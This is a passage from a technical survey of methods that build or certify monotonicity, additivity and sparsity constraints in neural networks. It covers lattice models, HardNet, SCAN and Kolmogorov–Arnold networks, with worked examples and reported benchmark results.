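The certified networks did best on every dataset, but their lead on loan defaults is within the margin of error. Their lead on the chest X-rays depends on the encoder, a large image network whose parameters the table omits. Liu and colleagues trained the encoder together with the certified part, while the lattice network and the trees used fixed image features. With fixed features, the certified network reached only 62.3%, lower than every other method in the table.

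A later built-in constraint, the switching activations of Sartor and colleagues, improved on these results for COMPAS, blog comments and loan defaults, and it needs no solver. Accuracy on such data is therefore no longer a good reason to certify a network after training. Certifying afterwards is still useful when someone already has an ordinary ReLU network or wants to keep its architecture.

### Fixing the level of violation instead of its price

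Multiplier methods adjust λ within a single training run. The designer states the highest permitted violation ε, and after each step the program updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (V − ε)),

where V is the current violation and η a step size. λ rises while the violation is too large and falls when there is room to spare. With η = 0, this is an ordinary fixed penalty.

For the two car sales, let V be the slope s and ε be zero. The best slope for a given λ is 4 − λ. If we start from λ = 0 with η = 0.5 and refit the line after each update, λ becomes 2, then 3, then 3.5, and the slope falls to 2, 1 and 0.5. λ approaches 4, the value at which the line is flat. If the second car had sold for €11,000, λ would have approached 10 with the same settings.

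Ramirez and colleagues measured about 5% more training time in a small classification task and less than 2% more in a task with sparse weights. However, the updates can oscillate. On their cosine example, the plain method never settles, while a damped version found the right point at every limit they tested. They also note that a λ that never stops growing is often a sign that the model cannot meet a requirement.

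Fixing the level of V doesn't guarantee that level on new inputs, because V covers only the points where the program measures it. Proving that the level holds on new inputs still requires a solver.

Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, made an earlier attempt to impose hard constraints through the optimiser, with a discouraging result. They trained a network to locate 17 joints of a walking person from a single image, and added six symmetry constraints, such as equal lengths for the left and right forearm. They imposed the soft constraints by penalising the squared differences. They imposed the hard constraints by approximating them with linear equations at each training step and choosing an update that satisfied those equations.

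The penalty combined with the Adam optimiser gave the best results. The best hard-constraint version came close but didn't meet the constraints exactly, even on the training images. It also took 3 to 32 seconds per step, compared with 0.8 to 1.6 for the penalties.

Márquez-Neila and colleagues attribute this to the number of constraints. Each image imposes six equations on the same weights, and the program could handle only a small batch of images at a time, so each step could undo the progress of earlier ones. Similar images also give nearly parallel equations, whose only common solution may be far from where the original constraints hold. The team reproduced the problem without a network by looking for a point at distance 10 from each of 200 centres that lay close together. When each step used a different subset of 20 centres, the hard-constraint method moved erratically and the penalty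 did much better.

This is good evidence against enforcing a separate equation for every example through shared weights. It is weaker evidence about requirements such as "at most half of the weights may be nonzero", which add a single equation for the whole network. Still, *Constrained deep networks* (2019) reports that researchers had largely avoided multiplier methods for deep networks because they were computationally demanding and unstable.

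### Correcting the output

Min and Azizan avoid this conflict between examples by correcting the output instead of the weights. Their HardNet adds a final layer that moves any forbidden output onto the allowed set. For a single condition a · y ≤ b on the outputs y, the layer computes

y − a · max(0, a · y − b) / ‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a. Suppose a network gives a lower and an upper estimate of a car's value, and the lower one must not exceed the upper. If the network produces 5 and 3, in thousands of euros, the layer changes both to 4. An output that already satisfies the condition stays as it is.

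Both a and b may depend on the input, and a similar formula handles many conditions at once, provided some output satisfies all of them and no condition's left-hand side is a combination of the others'. The property then holds for all weights and all inputs, so HardNet is a built-in constraint. Min and Azizan also prove that if the original networks can approximate any continuous function, the corrected ones can approximate any continuous function that obeys the conditions.

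In one experiment, networks learned a function on the range from −2 to 2, using 50 training points between −1.2 and 1.2, and their outputs had to avoid certain regions. HardNet had a mean squared error of 0.16 and no violations. A network trained with a penalty had an error of 2.36 and a largest violation of 3.70, both worse than for a network trained without one (1.85 and 3.16). In another experiment, networks had to solve optimisation problems with 50 equality and 50 inequality constraints. HardNet met every constraint, while the penalised network met all the inequalities but slightly missed all 50 equalities. All these networks had three layers, with 200 units in each hidden layer.

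The correction takes this little computation because each condition concerns the output at one input. Monotonicity compares outputs at different inputs, so HardNet can't make the price monotonic in a mileage that the network receives as an input. It could keep the predicted prices for 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 km in falling order if the network produced all three at once.

For that, the correction has to search other inputs. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman and colleagues replace the network's prediction f(x) with

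the largest f(x′) among all x′ ≤ x,

where x′ may be lower than x in the monotonic inputs and equals x in all others. If the network values a three-year-old car at €9,000 and an otherwise identical five-year-old one at €9,600, the newer car also gets at least €9,600. Raising a monotonic input only adds candidates to the search, so the largest value can't fall. This proves that the corrected predictions are monotonic, whatever the network computes. Taking the smallest value among all x′ ≥ x works too, and Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever version does better on the training data.

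The corrections are often needed. In data on cars' fuel consumption, 55% of the test examples had a violation in weight, engine displacement or horsepower. In data on heart disease, with two monotonic features, 99% did. Correcting the violations hardly affected accuracy. The squared error for fuel consumption rose from 9.33 to 9.63, and the accuracy for heart disease stayed at 85%.

The guarantee requires running the solver at every prediction, which takes a few seconds. That is far less than the 48 minutes it took to find the worst pair of inputs for one feature, because most of the input values are already fixed when the network prices a particular car. The time grows with the size of the network and much less with the number of monotonic features. These networks were tiny, with three layers of 12 or 16 units. A few seconds may be acceptable for a loan application, but not for a website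 that prices thousands of cars a minute.

The solver can also help during training. For each training example, Sivaraman and colleagues find the inputs that violate monotonicity most, label them and add them to the data. They use the example's own label in classification and the average of the predictions involved in regression. This removed 62% of the violations on test data on average, but rarely all of them. It also reduced the squared error for Boston house prices from 14.37 to 11.66 when the predicted price had to fall as the crime rate rose. With the correction at prediction time as well, the error was 11.07, compared with 12.06 for a deep lattice network.

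### Networks that are easy to check

Another way to save solver time is to choose an architecture for which proofs are cheap. Verifiers usually push a whole set of inputs through the network, and each layer adds some imprecision to the result. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, instead compute the output as the difference between two sign-constrained networks,

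f(x) = p(x) − q(x),

both of which are monotonic in every input. The difference can rise and fall, so this architecture does not guarantee a direction. What it gives is a range for the output whenever each input lies between known limits. If a is the corner of this box with all inputs at their lower limits and b the corner with all at their upper limits, then

p(a) − q(b) ≤ f(x) ≤ p(b) − q(a)

for every x in the box. Evaluating both networks at the two corners is all the work.

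The bounds always hold, but they may be too wide to be useful. Take f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| between 0 and 2, whose output lies between 0 and 1. Writing it as x − 2 · max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −2 and 2, while writing it as min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives −1 and 1. No difference of two nondecreasing functions can give narrower bounds, because their width is at least the total amount by which f rises and falls, which is 2.

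Fingerhut and colleagues therefore penalise the width of the bounds during training. On a test function with one input, the bounds without a penalty were 82% wider than the range found by sampling. A moderate penalty reduced this to 0.4% with no loss of accuracy, but a strong one flattened the learned function and made it less accurate. The architecture guarantees the bounds, so the penalty is needed only to narrow them.

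Their networks had 32 units per hidden layer in each part, two to eight layers and up to 100 inputs. With eight layers, the bounds were 5.1% wider than those from α-CROWN, a leading method for ordinary networks, but took about 1/20,000 of the time to compute. Simple interval arithmetic gives the same bounds for this architecture but takes about ten times as long. The tests covered only artificial functions, a pendulum and a pair of water tanks, and only two inputs of the 100-input function had a nonlinear effect.

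### What solvers can handle

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking whether a trained network is monotonic is exactly as hard as certifying its robustness, that is, proving that small input changes don't change the result too much. The same solvers can therefore do both. For sigmoid networks, checking monotonicity is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers. Existing monotonicity checkers therefore either handle only piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks, or sometimes return no answer.

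An annual competition compares these solvers. In its latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on graphics processors and splits the problem where they are too loose. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer programmes like those of Liu and colleagues. The benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But a typical task concerns tiny changes to one image, and many units can't switch on or off within such a small region, which simplifies the proof. A proof of monotonicity has to cover the whole domain. The largest certified network in Liu and colleagues' comparison had about 23,000 parameters, not counting the image encoder, which the proof did not cover. The proofs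 for their deeper networks also relied on dividing them into blocks.

Verification also faces practical obstacles. Robustness near one image concerns a single run of the network, whereas monotonicity compares two. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls such comparisons relational properties and notes that ordinary safety properties can't express them. The competition's standard file format could not describe several runs of the same network until a new version came out in 2026. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so very small violations can occur even when the proof is correct.

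Checking a penalised network with a solver works well for monotonicity, because a penalty with a safety margin can move the network clear of the boundary, and the solver can then confirm that the network is monotonic. It works badly for additivity, because a penalised network almost always keeps some trace of interaction, which the solver would find as a violation. At best, the solver could prove that the interaction stays below some small size, which means comparing four runs of the network. Sparsity in the weights needs no solver, since anyone can set the small weights to zero, count the rest and measure the accuracy again. A solver can't check named concepts, because nobody can write inequalities that specify which possible x-rays show a bone spur.

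## What do built-in constraints cost as the number of inputs grows?

A built-in constraint needs no solver after training, but it has drawbacks, some of which grow quickly with the number of inputs. The model may need more parameters, inequalities or memory than a computer can handle. It may lose accuracy if the constraint is wrong, for example if the architecture rules out a real interaction. Even if the constraint is correct, the model can still have thousands of curves, which is more than anyone has time to read.

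### Counting corners

A lattice with D inputs and two grid points per input has 2^D corner values, and making it monotonic in every input requires D · 2^(D−1) inequalities, so both numbers at least double with each added input.

| Inputs | Corner values | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |

Gupta and colleagues stopped at sixteen inputs, on a task with only 20,000 training examples, less than a third of the number of corner values. Prediction was fast even with twenty inputs, taking two microseconds with simplex interpolation. Training was harder because a full projection onto the inequalities after every step was too slow. They instead used a shortcut that follows each step until it reaches the boundary set by an inequality, then continues along that boundary. The parameters sometimes got stuck, but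 later random steps usually freed them.

Sixteen inputs was still an advance, because no method that guaranteed monotonicity had handled more than eleven in the nineteen earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues surveyed. The two methods that handled eleven were a pruned decision tree and a set of rules, and neither study used more than 1,728 examples.

### Many small lattices

*Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* (Canini, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) replaces the single large lattice with a weighted sum of small ones, each of which receives only a few of the inputs. L lattices of S inputs each have L · 2^S corner values in total. The largest task in the paper had 54 inputs, nine of them monotonic. A single lattice for all 54 would need about 18 quadrillion values, but the best ensemble needed only 22,400, with 350 lattices of six inputs each. This ensemble was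 0.25 to 0.3 percentage points more accurate than a random forest and needed about a tenth of the time and memory to make predictions.

A sum of small lattices can only represent interactions among inputs that share a lattice. If no lattice contains age, mileage and engine size together, the model can't represent an effect that depends on all three at once. Canini and colleagues guarantee monotonicity by requiring every small lattice to be monotonic and every weight in the sum to be non-negative. These requirements also rule out some monotonic models, because a sum can rise while one of its parts falls.

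So it matters which inputs share a lattice. The Crystals method first trains a separate two-input lattice for every pair (1,431 for 54 inputs) and measures how much the slope in one input changes with the other. In the faulty table of car prices, the slope in newness was 0.4 for cars in poor condition and −0.6 for cars in perfect condition. The squared difference, called the torsion, is 1. A torsion of zero means the two inputs don't interact, so they don't need to share a lattice. Crystals then swaps inputs between lattices until no swap brings more high-torsion pairs together. In a task with twelve inputs, this method worked much better than choosing subsets at random, and for medium-sized ensembles it took about a thousandth of the computation needed to try many random choices.

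An ensemble of small lattices uses fewer parameters than a single lattice over all the inputs only if each small lattice has few inputs. For a problem with 14 inputs, the most accurate ensemble had 300 lattices with nine inputs each, or 153,600 parameters. Canini and colleagues prove that a single lattice over all the inputs can represent any sum of smaller lattices if the smaller ones share their calibrators. Merging the 300 lattices into one reduced the number of parameters to 16,384 and made predictions ten times faster.

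### Lattices made of products

Morioka, Louidor and Bakst (2021), in *Monotonic Kronecker-Factored Lattice*, keep all the inputs in one lattice but no longer store its corner values separately. They write the function as a product,

f(x) = g₁(x₁) · g₂(x₂) · … · g_D(x_D),

where each factor is a piecewise linear function of one input. With two grid points per input, sixteen inputs need 32 numbers instead of 65,536. For a function that rises in several inputs, it is enough that no factor is ever negative and that the factors of the monotonic inputs never decrease. If all sixteen inputs are monotonic, that makes 48 inequalities instead of 524,288. (A product with a minus sign in front works too, if those factors never increase.)

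A single product is quite restrictive. With two inputs, its corner values must satisfy

f(0,0) · f(1,1) = f(1,0) · f(0,1).

The repaired table of car prices had the values 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, so the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.28. No product can represent this table, although it is monotonic. Adding a constant helps, since the table equals

0.7 − (0.7 − 0.4x₁)(1 − x₂).

More inputs generally require several products. Morioka and colleagues prove that each additional product enlarges the set of functions the sum can represent, until it includes every lattice function. For sixteen inputs with two grid points each, this takes at most 32,768 products, and with that many the saving is gone.

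Far fewer were enough in the experiments. On the public income dataset, which has 14 inputs, a sum of two products with eight grid points per input reached 86.2% accuracy with 395 parameters, while an ordinary lattice reached 85.5% with 16,552. On a task with 24 inputs, too many for one ordinary lattice, a sum of 100 products reached 69.5% with 19,520 parameters, while an ensemble of 100 small lattices reached 69.3% with 102,619. Accuracy is about the same, so the method mainly saves memory and training time.

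A sum of products guarantees monotonicity as strongly as an ordinary lattice does, but it loses one attraction of lattices, which is that each parameter can be read on its own. Every parameter in an ordinary lattice is the predicted price of a particular car. With a sum of products, a reader has to multiply and add parameters to recover even one of these corner values.

### Curves, pairs and triples

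A neural additive model needs one subnetwork per feature, so its size grows in proportion to the number of features. The number of possible interactions grows much faster. D features form D(D − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten features and 243,951 for 699. The same 699 features form about 57 million triples.

One way to save parameters is to let the features share their building blocks. In a neural basis model (NBM), which *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) introduced, a single network takes in one number and outputs the values of B basis functions h₁, …, h_B. Each feature has its own coefficients aᵢₖ, and its shape function is

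fᵢ(xᵢ) = Σ aᵢₖ hₖ(xᵢ), with the sum over k = 1, …, B.

The proof of additivity still holds because fᵢ still depends only on xᵢ. The curves can no longer take any shape independently of one another, but the restriction is mild with enough basis functions. With the network sizes that Kishimoto and colleagues used, each subnetwork of a neural additive model has about 6,400 parameters, or 4.5 million for 699 features. The shared network has about 63,000, and 100 coefficients per feature bring the total to 133,000.

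Sharing saves far less computation, because the network must still run once for each feature, or once for each pair if the model has pairwise terms. Kishimoto and colleagues could not run either kind of model with all pairs on more than 100 features, even with 80 gigabytes of graphics memory. They instead fix the number of terms and let training choose the features. With this method, a model with 500 curves and 500 pairs ran on up to 50,000 features. But the modeler must choose both the number of terms and the limit of two features per term before training.

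### Letting training choose the interactions

Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, remove the second of these decisions. Their model is a weighted sum of a fixed number of basis functions, usually a few hundred. Each one has the form

M(x) = σ(α₁B₁(x₁) + α₂B₂(x₂) + … + α_D B_D(x_D)),

where each Bⱼ is a smooth step in one feature and σ is the sigmoid. The weights αⱼ are positive and sum to 1. Because the sigmoid bends the sum, all features with a substantial weight can interact. If only αⱼ for age is large, M is practically a curve for age, and if three weights are large, it is a three-way interaction.

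Training learns a score for each feature in each basis function. A softmax turns these scores into weights by dividing each score by a number called the temperature, taking the exponential and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Training starts at a temperature of 3, where three features with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At a temperature of 0.3, their weights are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001. Lowering the temperature during training therefore concentrates each basis function on a few features. A second set of scores, shared by all basis functions, helps remove irrelevant features from the whole model.

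A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so every basis function still depends on every feature when training ends. Park and colleagues then set all weights of 0.01 or less to zero, which changes the predictions slightly. After this cut, anyone can check which features each basis function uses, and all other interactions are exactly zero. The architecture guarantees only that fewer than 100 features remain in each basis function, because the weights sum to 1. The number is small in practice because of training.

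The tests covered nine public datasets, each split at random ten times into training, validation and test data. These are the results on the three with the most features. Microsoft (964,933 rows) and Yahoo (709,877 rows) are search-ranking tasks. Madelon is an artificial task in which only 20 features matter, through their interactions.

| Model | Microsoft, 136 features (error) | Yahoo, 699 features (error) | Madelon, 500 features (area under ROC curve) |
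|---|---|---|---|
| Neural basis model | 0.770 | 0.783 | 0.670 |
| EBM | 0.759 | 0.775 | 0.818 |
| SCAN | 0.744 | 0.763 | 0.895 |
| XGBoost | 0.712 | 0.731 | 0.894 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.605 |

SCAN did better than the other additive models here, though the EBM beat it on a smaller wine dataset. XGBoost had a lower error on all four regression datasets. The unrestricted network did poorly on Madelon, which shows that a model allowed to use every interaction doesn't necessarily find the right ones when 480 features are useless.

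The saving in computation is large. On artificial data with 300 features, SCAN made one pass through 10,000 examples in 0.45 seconds, using 0.11 gigabytes of memory. A method that fits every pair of features separately took about an hour, and the neural additive and neural basis models that included all pairs ran out of memory.

Park and colleagues also prove that, as the number of examples grows, the probability of selecting exactly the true set of curves and interactions approaches 1. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible fit and that every combination of feature values can occur. The second assumption fails under concurvity, as in the fleet where every car drives exactly 15,000 km a year.

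In its most ambitious application, SCAN predicted from the activity of 12,502 genes whether chemotherapy would remove all invasive breast cancer. These genes form about 78 million pairs, but the final model used only 53 curves, seven pairs and one triple. On 182 patients from a separate group, its area under the ROC curve was 0.726, compared with 0.714 for an EBM. Each figure varied by about 0.02 between training runs, so the two models performed about equally well. Only 57 of the 306 patients in the training data had responded completely. The model has more terms (61) than there were responders, so the selected genes are at best suggestions for further research.

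### How many plots can a person read?

In principle, 61 plots describe the gene model almost completely, because the terms that Park and colleagues left out change the log-odds by less than 0.03. Their figure shows the ten largest curves and a diagram of the interactions. To work out a prediction by hand, a reader needs all 61 plots, and the three-way interaction does not fit on a two-dimensional heat map.

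No one could understand the whole of a model that includes every pair of 699 features. It would have 243,951 heat maps, and looking at each one for ten seconds would take 85 working days. Like a model with three features, it would still be a sum of terms that each use at most two features, and its plots would be just as exact.

The limit for a human reader lies between these cases, but the work on large additive models does not show where. Kishimoto and colleagues write that a large number of shape functions becomes unmanageable, and Jia and colleagues write that interactions often make a model harder to interpret, but neither group tested its claim on readers. Jia and colleagues limited their models to between one and eight interactions. Ustun and Rudin cite an estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, but a reader can look at printed plots one after another.

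Additivity still helps a reader who examines only some of the curves. For a single prediction, a program can sort the contributions by size, show the largest ten and add up the rest. The reader then knows exactly how much the unread curves contribute in total, but not why.

Monotonicity is less of a problem as the number of inputs grows. A guarantee for sixteen inputs is just sixteen short statements, such as "more kilometres never raise the price", and a user can rely on them without looking at any of the 65,536 corner values.

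### The size and depth of monotonic networks

In a network with non-negative weights, each constrained weight adds only one simple inequality, so the number of inequalities grows linearly with the number of constrained weights. However, the network may have to be deeper or larger than an unrestricted one.

Daniels and Velikova's 2010 theorem uses as many hidden layers as there are inputs. The construction shows only that this many layers are enough, although Gupta and colleagues cite it as showing that they are required. Mikulincer and Reichman (2024), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, prove that a constant depth is enough. Their networks have non-negative weights and threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a certain level and 0 otherwise.

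A network of this kind with four layers, counting the output layer, can fit any n distinct data points exactly, as long as no point has a lower target than another point whose inputs are all equal or smaller. With d inputs, dn + 2n units are enough. Four layers are therefore also enough to approximate any continuous monotonic function to within any error ε > 0 everywhere on the unit cube. The smaller depth matters because deep networks with non-negative weights are hard to train, and the older construction has 51 layers for 50 inputs.

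Two layers are not always enough. Suppose the target is 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). A hidden unit that is on at (0, 0) is on at all four points, so it only adds a constant. If any other unit is on at (1, 1), its two weights add up to at least its threshold. Twice the larger weight is at least this sum, so the unit is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2). Therefore, if the output is 1 higher at (1, 1) than at (0, 0), it must also be at least 0.5 higher at (2, 0) or (0, 2), where the target is still 0. Mikulincer and Reichman use only the last three points, but a two-layer network can fit those if its output layer may add a constant. They leave open whether three layers are always enough.

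Constant depth does not mean small size. If the function's slope is at most L, the theorem guarantees a network with

(d + 2) · (L√d / ε)^d

units. For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 units for two inputs and about 12 quadrillion for ten. Many functions need far fewer, but the construction covers the cube with a fine grid, so in the worst case it has the same trouble as a lattice.

A constrained network can also need more units than an unrestricted one to fit data points. Suppose that each of n points is at least as high as the previous one in every input, and that their targets are all different. Along this chain, a unit with non-negative weights can switch on once and cannot switch off again, so the first layer needs about n units to tell the points apart. A unit with weights of both signs can switch on and off repeatedly if the chain is curved. Unrestricted deep networks can fit the points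 with a number of units proportional to √n.

The strongest result concerns functions that are monotonic themselves. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that there are monotonic functions h on the d-dimensional unit cube such that:

- for any fixed ε > 0, an unrestricted threshold network whose size grows only polynomially with d comes within ε of h everywhere;
- every network with non-negative weights that comes within 1/2 of h everywhere has at least e^(d^α) units, for some fixed α > 0.

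Enforcing monotonicity through the signs of the weights can rule out an efficient solution even when the true function is monotonic. Non-negative weights prevent a network from subtracting one intermediate result from another, which an unrestricted network can do and still produce a monotonic output. The proof draws on a result about logic circuits, that some monotonic functions need vastly larger circuits without NOT gates than with them. The function h extends one such function, a graph property that Éva Tardos introduced, from the corners of the cube to its interior, using the same multilinear formula that lattices use.

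For practical purposes, the theorem describes only a worst case, and it gives no value for α. If α were 0.1, the bound for 100 inputs would be only about five units. The function is also unlike the relationships found in data on cars or loans. The theorem applies only to networks that get their monotonicity from non-negative weights, so it does not cover the method of Nolte and colleagues, which bounds the slopes and leaves the signs of the weights free.

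### Accuracy when the constraint is false

A constraint can reduce accuracy when the target violates it, and more inputs create more possible violations. Suppose that D inputs vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and that the target is the sum of all inputs plus the product of every pair. Each input contributes 1/3 to the variance of the target, and each pair contributes 1/9. An additive model can't represent the products, so it misses 14% of the variance with two inputs and 60% with ten, where there are 45 pairs. Real interactions are rarely all equally strong, so this example exaggerates the loss, but it shows how many small omissions can add up.

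Requiring monotonicity often doesn't reduce accuracy when experts have good reasons for it. Gupta and colleagues trained a model to decide whether two business listings described the same company, using nine features and 8,000 training examples. They required the model to be monotonic in the seven features that measured similarity, such as the similarity between the two names. Removing this constraint lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Canini and colleagues also found that monotonicity helped on the income data. It slightly lowered a lattice's accuracy on the training examples but raised it from 84.96% to 85.36% on new ones, because the unconstrained lattice had fitted some of the noise.

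Canini and colleagues' lattice ensemble, with 29 inputs, 21 of them monotonic, tied with a random forest on test examples drawn the same way as the training data, which were mostly difficult cases. On a more realistic test set that included more countries, the ensemble scored 91.15% and the random forest 90.51%. Canini and colleagues credit the constraints with this lead. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and they did not report results for the same ensemble without the constraints.

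## Which constraints survive when layers are stacked, and which become empty?

Many modern networks have dozens of layers, and designers usually constrain each layer separately. It therefore matters whether a property that every layer has also holds for the whole network. Mathematicians call a property that always carries over in this way closed under composition, where composing two functions means feeding the output of one into the other.

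### Monotonicity survives

Let f be the first layer and g the second, both monotonic in all their inputs. Write x ≤ x′ if no entry of x is larger than the corresponding entry of x′. Then

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′), because f is monotonic;
f(x) ≤ f(x′) implies g(f(x)) ≤ g(f(x′)), because g is monotonic.

Two stacked monotonic layers form a monotonic function, and deep lattice networks apply this rule from layer to layer. The guarantee holds only if every layer is monotonic, because a single unconstrained layer can reverse the direction of an input's effect. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) constrain only some layers of a language model, so they do not claim that the whole model is monotonic.

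Convexity is less robust to stacking. Both x² and the straight line −x are convex, but applying the second to the first gives −x², which is not. The convex networks described earlier stayed convex only because their later layers were also nondecreasing.

### Additivity does not

The product of two inputs is a pure interaction, yet two additive layers can compute it, because

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4.

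The first layer computes u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, each a sum of functions of one input. The second computes u²/4 − v²/4, which is the sum of a function of u and a function of v. For the inputs 2 and 3, u is 5, v is −1 and the output is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6.

In the 1950s, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that two additive layers can do far more than multiply. Every continuous function of n inputs on a box, with each input between 0 and 1, has the form

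f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q(φ_q1(x₁) + … + φ_qn(xₙ)), with the sum over q = 1, …, 2n + 1,

where every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. For ten inputs, that makes 210 inner curves and 21 outer ones. The equality is exact, as *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) points out, whereas the universal approximation theorem promises only an arbitrarily close fit. Requiring every layer of a two-layer network to be additive therefore excludes no continuous function at all, which makes it an empty constraint.

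The theorem's curves can be extremely jagged, even fractal, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *KAN* that machine-learning researchers had largely dismissed the theorem as useless in practice for this reason. But requiring smooth curves still leaves the additive constraint empty if the network can have more layers. Multiplication needs only straight lines and parabolas, so a deep enough stack of smooth additive layers can compute any polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a box as closely as desired.

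Ordinary networks show even more directly that requiring additive layers is an empty constraint once layers are stacked. A unit in an ordinary network adds up terms of the form w · σ(h), one for each unit h in the previous layer, plus a constant. This is already a sum of functions of one variable each, so every ordinary network is a stack of additive layers whose curves are all copies of σ, scaled by the weights.

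### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Liu and colleagues still built an architecture, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), on the theorem. Each connection has its own trainable curve, a spline plus a fixed smooth function, and each unit adds up what it receives. A KAN can have any number of layers and is described by their sizes, so a [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden units and one output.

A KAN with a single layer and one output is an additive model, so its curves mean the same thing as those of a neural additive model. In a deeper KAN, the first layer's curves still show exactly how each input affects each hidden unit, but from the second layer on, the horizontal axis shows the value of a hidden unit instead of an input such as a car's age or mileage. In a two-layer KAN that computes the product x₁x₂, for example, the plots are four straight lines and two parabolas. They are all correct,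 but none of them shows that raising x₁ increases the output when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative. To see that, a reader has to combine the six formulas. This takes only school algebra for two layers of familiar curves, but beyond that it soon becomes unmanageable, and *CVKAN* (2025) names depth as a general limit on how interpretable KANs are.

A stack can also compute the same function in several ways. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to multiply, it used

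2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²)

instead of the formula above. In a single additive layer, this kind of ambiguity arises only when the features are related, as with age and mileage in the fleet of cars. In a KAN it arises even when the inputs are completely independent.

Training a KAN can reveal an unexpected and instructive decomposition of a formula. In relativity, combining two velocities u and v, measured as fractions of the speed of light, gives (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues needed five layers when they built a KAN for this formula by hand, but training and pruning produced one with two. Two layers are enough because the formula equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v). Physicists already call artanh u the rapidity, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a KAN could help someone discover such a concept. They also admit that compact solutions can be harder to interpret, because they squeeze information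 into fewer units than people are used to.

### What the sparsity penalties add

Since the additive form excludes nothing, Liu and colleagues rely on penalties to get networks that people can read. They measure the size of a curve by its average absolute value on the training data. The first penalty is the sum of these sizes. The second is an entropy,

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is curve i's share of the total size in its layer. Take a layer with four curves of size 1 each and another with one curve of size 4 and three of size 0. The sum is 4 in both, but the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, in the first and 0 in the second. The entropy therefore favours a few large curves over many small ones, and Liu and colleagues found that the sum alone did not make their networks sparse enough.

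After training, a program removes every hidden unit whose largest incoming or largest outgoing curve has a size below 0.01. In a demonstration on data from exp(sin(πx) + y²), this step reduced five hidden units to one. A user then recognised the three curves that were left as a sine, a square and an exponential, replaced them with these functions and trained the remaining constants. This recovered the correct formula, with its constants accurate to two decimal places.

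The removal step is necessary in practice because the optimiser may not reach exactly zero, even when an absolute penalty puts the minimum there, as in the earlier example with one interaction. Bagrow and Bongard (2025) write in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* that adding such a penalty to the loss and training with Adam, a standard optimiser, generally makes coefficients small but not zero. Removal guarantees that a unit is gone, but how many units remain, and whether their curves have recognisable shapes, depends on the data and on λ.

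### Later tests of KANs

Bagrow and Bongard trained a KAN with an added multiplication unit on the function sin(x)/x. It predicted accurately, but no simple formula fitted any of its active curves. Their alternative uses gates that can close completely to select from a list of familiar functions for each curve during training, and it found a sine multiplied by 1/x. They score each network by the share of its active curves that a short formula can approximate closely. The first KAN scored 0% and their alternative scored 100%. They note that the score assesses each curve separately, so a network with a perfect score can still amount to an unwieldy formula.

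The usual way to turn a trained KAN into a formula is also unreliable. It fits a list of candidate functions to each curve separately, and several candidates often fit about equally well. Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, found that small changes, such as a different random starting point, often led to different formulas for the same data. Their method instead puts each candidate into the network, retrains briefly and keeps the one with the lowest overall error. On data from known physical laws, this reduced the median test error by up to 99.8% and gave more consistent formulas.

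The most thorough inspection of a larger KAN is in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026). They trained a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, with about 10 million parameters, replacing some of the usual layers with KAN layers. They could reconstruct all 884,736 curves in these layers. Of these, 0.4% were inactive, and 87.8% differed from the best-fitting straight line by more than a tenth of their own size. A person spending ten seconds on each curve would need 307 working days to look at them all, and the curves would still be plotted against the values of hidden units.

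Alves and Vicente also tested how many of the most active curves a program could closely match with one of six simple formulas. The answer depended on the spline's grid, which sets how flexible each curve is:

| Grid intervals per curve | Curves that a simple formula matches | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 0.288 |
| 5 | 18.7% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.371 |

With a grid of only two intervals, simple formulas matched about 63% of the most active curves even before training. Much of the apparent simplicity therefore came from the coarse grid. The grid is also a built-in constraint, and unlike additivity in every layer, it limits the shapes each curve can take.

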